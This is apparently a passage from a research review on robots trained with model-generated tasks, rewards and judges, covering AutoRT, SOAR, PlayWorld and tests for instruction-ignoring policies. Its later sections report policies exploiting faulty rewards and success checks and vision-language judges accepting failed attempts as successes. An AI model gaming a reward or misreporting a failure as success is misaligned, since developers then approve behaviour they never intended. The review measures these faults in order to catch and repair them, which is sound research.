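Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 proposed tasks and judged 31 (12%) unsafe or infeasible. The filter meant to remove such tasks caught 17 of the 31 (55%) but also rejected 28 acceptable ones, and the acceptable share rose only from 88% to 93%. The 14 bad tasks that passed were all meant for teleoperation, where the prompt asked for complex and creative tasks. The human operators refused all 14.

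The written rules made a larger difference in five scenes deliberately stocked with hazards, such as sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules or a filter, only 18% of the proposals were acceptable. Adding the rules to the prompt that generated tasks raised this to 70%. Also using the rules to filter the proposals raised it to 83%, which still left 5 unsuitable tasks among the 30 that passed. The robots therefore also had force limits and emergency stops, and people removed dangerous objects beforehand.

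AutoRT was a system for collecting data, and its robots did not improve as they worked. In a separate test, Ahn and colleagues retrained RT-1 on a mixture of its original data and AutoRT's. The retrained model succeeded in 3 of 24 attempts at picking things up from different heights, up from 0, and in 3 of 10 attempts at wiping, up from 1. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

### Retraining robots on their own attempts

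*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) added the missing retraining step with SOAR, a system run on five robot arms. People wrote two to six tasks for each scene, and a vision-language model selected those that were currently possible. The model was not good enough to invent tasks itself, because it might suggest opening a microwave that the arm could not reach.

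A formula then chose among the possible tasks:

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau_i\ \text{feasible}}\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{n(\tau_i)+1}}$$

Here n(τᵢ) is the number of earlier attempts at task τᵢ, and N is the total for all feasible tasks. Since N is the same for every candidate, the formula picks the task with the fewest attempts. It does not use the robot's success rate, so it spreads practice evenly rather than targeting tasks of suitable difficulty.

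An image-editing model turned each instruction into a picture of the next subgoal, and the policy tried to make the scene match it. After each attempt, the vision-language model used the final image to classify the result as a success or a failure. In a check of 546 attempts, it labelled every real success correctly, but 37% of the attempts it labelled as successes had failed.

SOAR could still learn from these attempts because it retrained the policy to reach images that the robot had produced, whether or not they matched the instruction. After about 120 robot-hours of practice in ten scenes, average success rose from 28% to 57%, with gains in every scene. Zhou and colleagues also trained a policy that took the written instruction directly and so depended on correct labels. On six tasks, this policy's success rate rose from 0% to 32%, while the image-based policy's rose from 33% to 58%.

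Both policies learned from the same autonomous data, so this comparison shows that the learning method matters but does not test the choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tested the policy in the scenes where the practice took place, so the gains may not carry over to new scenes.

### Robot play in PlayWorld

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) used model-set tasks to collect training data for a world model. Given a view of the table, a vision-language model proposes a short task, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. If an object has left the marked workspace, the task is to move it back towards the centre. A VLA, π0.5, then carries out the task. The system ran for up to eight hours at a time without supervision, including overnight, although people occasionally monitored it and reset the scene.

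The prompt encourages unusual wording because π0.5 behaves less predictably when given an unfamiliar verb or description. This unpredictability is useful for training a world model, which has to predict failed grasps and collisions as well as successes.

Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of robot play and compared it with 6 hours of human task demonstrations and with data from people playing freely with the objects. They trained a world model on each set and used it to predict video of robots handling the same objects. The table gives LPIPS, which measures how different the predicted images look from the real ones, so lower is better.

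| Event | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With the same amount of data, robot play gave the best predictions in every category. Its advantage over human demonstrations was small for successes and larger for most other events. However, robot policies produced more than 80% of the test clips, and versions of π0.5 alone produced almost a quarter, so the test favoured data collected by a robot policy.

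Across 18 policies, the success rates predicted by the resulting world model had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Reinforcement learning inside the world model raised a policy's success on physical tasks by up to 65%. When Yin and colleagues instead used a world model trained on human demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit the model's mistakes and could end up worse on the real robot. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that most humanoid robots still stop learning once deployed, but that world models are gradually replacing people in checking updates.

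PlayWorld is good evidence that robots can collect useful data without constant supervision. Yin and colleagues compared robot play with human data, but not with robot play on other tasks, so their results do not show that the vision-language model chose good tasks. A fixed list of commands in randomly varied wording might have produced just as many slips and collisions. The task proposer also kept no record of what the world model already predicted well, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot collected many redundant trajectories. They considered choosing actions that would most reduce the world model's uncertainty, but found this hard to run reliably on a robot while the model was still changing.

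### The human help these loops still need

All four systems depended on people, though at different stages.

| System | Human help before practice | Human help during practice |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRT | Wrote the rules and set the areas where robots could drive | Supervised, teleoperated, swapped objects and sometimes reset scenes |
| SOAR | Supplied earlier demonstrations, wrote the task lists and installed barriers | Did not reset the scene between attempts |
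| PlayWorld | Chose the objects and marked the workspace | Monitored occasionally and reset scenes |
| SIMA 2 | Recorded most of the training data and compared attempts to calibrate the scoring model | Supplied no demonstrations in ASKA |

AutoRT needed the most human help while it was running. One person could supervise three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones, and had to keep the robots in sight unless their workspace was fenced off. SOAR and PlayWorld needed less attention, partly because their arms stayed at a table. SOAR's transparent barriers stopped objects from falling off the table overnight, and PlayWorld limited how far each joint could move.

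Dong and colleagues point out that a program can reset a simulated scene, but someone or something has to physically reset a real one. One solution is to have the robot practise tasks that undo each other. *Tether* (2026), a system for autonomous robot play, uses six such tasks, including moving a toy pineapple from a table to a shelf and back again. SOAR's lists contain similar pairs, such as putting a block in a bowl and taking it out.

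If the robot fails one of these tasks, it can often try again or attempt a different task from wherever the objects ended up. But this approach excludes tasks the robot cannot undo, such as cracking an egg. To practise those, the robot would still need people to supply fresh materials.

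## Behavioural tests for distortion

Distortion is behaviour that scores well on the generated tasks but departs from what the developer intended. A policy can ignore its instruction, satisfy the success check without reaching the goal, or repeat mistakes that a judge model marks as correct. These faults may not lower the training score, so a test must change or measure something that the score does not depend on. A fault in a policy trained on generated data may not come from the generator, because templates and human-written data can cause the same behaviour. Only a comparison with them can show whether the generator is the cause.

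### Policies that ignore the instruction

If nearly every recording of a closed drawer comes with a request to open it, a policy can learn to open any closed drawer it sees, whatever the request. This is similar to blind question answering, except that the policy ignores the words instead of the image.

*APT* (2026) derives how little such a policy loses. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, and let H measure uncertainty. Then

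$$0\ \le\ H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\ \le\ H(\ell\mid v)$$

The difference in the middle is the extra prediction loss of the best policy that sees only the image. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If the instruction is to open the drawer in 95% of the drawer recordings and to close it in 5%, that uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Using the words therefore lowers the training loss only a little, and *APT* argues that the policy tends to learn the simpler solution of relying on the image alone.

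Researchers look for this fault by keeping the scene the same and changing the instruction.

| New instruction | A policy that follows instructions | A policy that acts on the scene alone |
|---|---|---|
| The same request in other words | Completes the task | Completes the task |
| A different target in the same scene | Goes to the new target | Goes to the old target |
| Blank or nonsense | Has no basis for choosing a task | Completes the old task |

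Rewording an instruction cannot distinguish a policy that follows it from one that ignores it, because both should succeed. Rewording can show that a policy depends on particular phrases. In a test by Wanna's group, for example, paraphrases halved OpenVLA's success. Swapping the target or leaving the instruction blank tests more directly whether a policy uses the instruction.

#### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

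The standard LIBERO benchmark cannot reveal the fault either, because its test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, from a class of policies that score above 90% on the original benchmark. Success rates fell to zero or nearly zero when the objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after the objects moved.

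If a robot's performance collapses after objects are moved, that is mostly evidence that it memorised their positions, not that it ignores language. The evidence about language comes from individual examples. Given the instruction "xxx", a robot moved almost exactly as it did when asked to put the salad dressing in the basket. It also reached for the dressing when the bottle was missing, and picked up a can of alphabet soup that stood in the bottle's place.

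Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how seven kinds of change affected ten policies. For the language changes, a language model rewrote the instructions, for example by adding irrelevant chat or describing an object by its use. The table shows success rates for four of the policies.

| Policy | Original tasks | Reworded instructions | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
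| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 15.8% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 63.3% | 66.4% |

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that seemed to cope well with new wording. When they gave it a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on the group of tasks that involve picking out an object, and dropped sharply only on the long, multi-step tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

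Scores on reworded instructions have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on LIBERO-Plus's language changes and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change. However, a policy could reach 91.2% on the language changes while ignoring the instruction, and tests that swap the target still show policies doing this. In *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT lifted the original target in 90% of episodes with an empty instruction, and OpenWAM did so in 92%. When the instruction named a new target, OpenVLA-OFT still lifted the original one in 94% of episodes and never lifted the new one.

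In some of these failures, the instruction still affects what the robot does. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that on LIBERO's "Goal" tasks, altered instructions often made the robot perform another behaviour from its training data. The instructions worked more like labels for memorised behaviours than descriptions of what to do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) proposes that repetitive training instructions may cause this, because a policy can learn to use them only to identify the task.

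Model-written instructions did not cause these failures, because the tested policies learned the LIBERO tasks from instructions generated from templates. The data may not be the only cause, since *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that VLA designs trained on the same data can differ in how readily they take visual shortcuts.

Fei and colleagues trained one policy in LIBERO-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, partly on model-written instructions. Its further training used more than 20,000 trajectories with varied scenes, cameras and lighting, up to 4,000 of which had instructions rewritten by a language model. Its success on reworded instructions rose from 81.0% to 85.8%. The test included 1,537 language tasks, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the gain. But language models had rewritten both the training and the test instructions, so the policy may partly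 have learned their style. The rewriting also left the goals unchanged, so the gain does not show that the policy became better at choosing the object that the instruction names.

#### Counterfactual instructions as a cure

Generated data can also reduce the fault if it breaks the link between the scene and the task. Glossop and colleagues designed CAST to do this. For a wheeled robot, it works as follows:

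1. A program splits each recorded route where the robot turns, and labels each piece with one of six basic commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes instructions for the whole route from its images, then removes those that contradict the basic commands.
3. At each split, Gemini proposes something else that the robot could have done, with a matching basic command. If the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, the alternative might be to turn left towards a door.
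4. A small policy trained only on the basic commands produces the first eight steps of the alternative.
5. The VLA trains on the original routes and the alternatives together.

The same image now appears with several instructions that require different actions. Glossop and colleagues express the aim as a lower bound on the information that the instruction ℓ gives about the action a, once the observation o is known. With c as the basic command,

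$$I(a;\ell\mid o)\ \ge\ H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid \ell,o)$$

If the robot always goes forward at a junction, both terms are zero and the bound guarantees nothing. If it goes left, right and forward equally often, and the instruction determines which way it goes, the bound is log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. The paper describes the link between this bound and CAST as heuristic.

Eleven people checked 440 of the generated labels. They judged about 60% of the instructions for recorded routes correct, and about 70% of the counterfactual ones. The most common mistake was misdescribing how the motion related to the surroundings. Some of the alternative endings would probably have caused a collision. As with DIAL, a policy still benefited from the data despite its many errors.

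Adding the counterfactual data raised success by 27 percentage points on 27 navigation tasks in real buildings and a park, with five trials per task. Over 60 trials per policy, it raised a robot arm's success rate by the same amount, which doubled it. Both gains are too large to be easily explained by luck. However, the policies with counterfactual data also had more training examples, and there was no control with the same amount of additional ordinary data, so the larger dataset alone could explain the gains. The arm results are some evidence against this, because the two policies performed about equally well without distracting objects, where more data alone might also have been expected to help.

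The two policies trained without counterfactual data also bear on whether model-written instructions cause poor instruction following. The navigation policy, trained on instructions written by Gemini, largely ignored language. The arm's policy, trained on human-written instructions from Bridge, often wavered between plausible actions when several objects were present. Both policies followed instructions unreliably, but this is not a controlled comparison because the robots and tasks differed. Neither CAST nor the LIBERO tests compared otherwise identical policies trained on human-written and model-written instructions.

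*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) cites several studies in which counterfactual demonstrations reduced reliance on shortcuts. It also cautions that making a policy more responsive to language does not necessarily help it reach a target that has moved. An instruction can become a shortcut if the policy uses "pick up the mug" to recall where the mug stood in the demonstrations. Developers therefore need to move the target as well as change its name.

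### Rewards and checks that accept the wrong behaviour

When a reward or success check is wrong, a policy can score well without doing the task. Song and colleagues, for example, found a faulty bottle-shaking check under which a policy trained by reinforcement learning could earn full marks just by lifting the bottle. Repairs that make a task easier can have a similar effect, because the policy passes without practising the skill the developer intended.

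Eureka is the best-known system for generating reward code, and Jena and colleagues list it with Text2Reward and other systems that produce rewards. A language model writes a reward function, a policy trains on it in simulation, and the model revises the code based on the results. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83%).

However, that comparison measured how well the policies scored on each task, not how often they found an unintended way to score. For example, a simulated robot can run fast with a gait that would damage a real machine. To find out whether generated rewards are easier to exploit, a developer would have to train policies on both kinds of reward and label the behaviour by hand or with a measurement that neither reward uses.

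The evidence of exploitation is much weaker than the evidence of high scores. The RAI Institute's account of exploited model-written rewards doesn't report how often exploitation occurred or compare them with human-written rewards. Song and colleagues found defects in human-written checks, so exploitable checks are not unique to language models. The available evidence does not show whether model-written checks are worse.

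Developers have tried several remedies. The RAI Institute revised rewards using a vision-language model's feedback, but this did not solve the problem. Song and colleagues staged wrong outcomes, which can expose a faulty check before a policy trains on it. In the experiment on computer-use agents, the most valuable filter was comparing the check's results with those of independent judges. For robots, the value of this comparison depends on how well the judges can tell success from failure.

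### How often judge models accept failures

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. Each judge received the instruction and the images or video, and decided whether the robot had succeeded. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

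One source consists of 30 household episodes in which a real robot arm followed a script that ended in failure. Because every episode is a failure, the share each judge accepts is its false-positive rate.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Failed episodes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.69 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 47% |
| RoboReward-8B, built to score robots | 0.62 | 100% |
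| RoboFAC-7B, built to detect failures | 0.51 | 0% |

RoboFAC-7B's perfect result is misleading because the model labels nearly every attempt a failure, including successful ones. The other percentages are rough, as Gemini 3 Flash accepted 43% instead of 60% in a separate run on the same 30 episodes. The study did not include the newest general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but on assembly tasks that depend on contact, none had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. When Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's reasoning, they found that it often mentioned an ambiguity and then interpreted it as success. In one episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. This was an informal inspection of one model's mistakes, so it does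 not show how common the bias is.

Accepting failed attempts does the most damage when the policy is weak. Suppose a judge labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly. If the policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, 54% of the attempts the judge accepts are failures. If the policy succeeds in 80% of its attempts, only 7% are. SOAR, where more than a third of the accepted attempts had failed, was closer to the first case.

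*VLAW* (2026), which trains a policy and a world model together, reports that its reward model was too optimistic when limited to yes-or-no answers. A stricter threshold, which accepted an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, substantially reduced false acceptances in a check of 40 hand-labelled trajectories. Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome helped less in FailBench, raising Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy by about 2 points.

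Adding more judges also helped only slightly. A majority vote of the three strongest judges reached 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge on the same pooled attempts. The vote should have reached roughly 0.82 if their mistakes had been independent, so different models share some of their errors.

A judge's error rate can also change as the policy learns. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a simple tray task in which the robot sometimes left an object hovering instead of placing it. Training the policy on correctly labelled attempts reduced the number of hovers the judge accepted, but the judge accepted a larger share of the hovers that remained. A developer who measured the judge only on the first policy's attempts would underestimate its later error rate.

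### What training on a judge's verdicts does

*RoboReward* (2026) gives an example of how a mistaken score can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. It gave 2 out of 5 to another robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on policies. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained one set of policies on scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges images of the attempt against the instruction, and another set on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Both sets started from the same policy and had the same amount of training.

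The Robometer policies' success rate rose by 10 percentage points from 17%, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong, upper drawer rose by 11 points from 14%. With the simulator's record as the reward, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than 2 points, which could be chance. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also increased wrong-drawer failures.

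The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot. The table shows 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Reward used in training | Task completed | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. Robometer's overall accuracy would also have reassured them. It ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were of other kinds and easy to recognise.

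#### Why the wrong behaviour grows

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. If the starting policy π₀ produces trajectory τ with probability π₀(τ), the best policy under reward r produces it with probability

$$\pi(\tau)\ \propto\ \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β allows larger changes. With gentle training, a type of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for the behaviours it competes with. It does not have to score higher than success.

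In the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If β is 0.5 and every attempt receives the average score for its type, the formula raises the share of successes from 17% to 30% and the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures become rarer. The measured changes were similar in size.

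This gives developers a test to run before training. They run the starting policy, label the outcome of each attempt and score the attempts with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score above the average of the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The test needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions held in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues had made seven of them before training. In one block-stacking arrangement that the test flagged, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. The test doesn't require a learned reward model, so a developer could also apply it to generated reward code.

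The repair in the table's last row uses the simulator to return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position after each attempt. A program then renders the images again and scores them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earns a low score. In the flagged stacking arrangement, wrong-block stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it would not work for a robot that trains only in the real world. It also targets only one kind of mistake, and would not help with an object that hovers above the right tray.

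The control with the simulator's record shows that the reward model caused the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Neither this study nor FailBench tested a task generator, because Luo and colleagues defined their two tasks themselves and FailBench took its recordings and instructions from existing datasets. Neither therefore measured whether a judge is more lenient on tasks that the same model wrote, which is the particular risk in systems such as SIMA 2, where Gemini models both set the tasks and score the attempts. A researcher could measure this by having the generator and an unrelated model judge the same attempts at generated and human-written tasks, with people supplying the correct labels. If the generator accepted more failures than the unrelated judge, and the gap was wider on the generator's own tasks, the model would be making the same errors in both roles.
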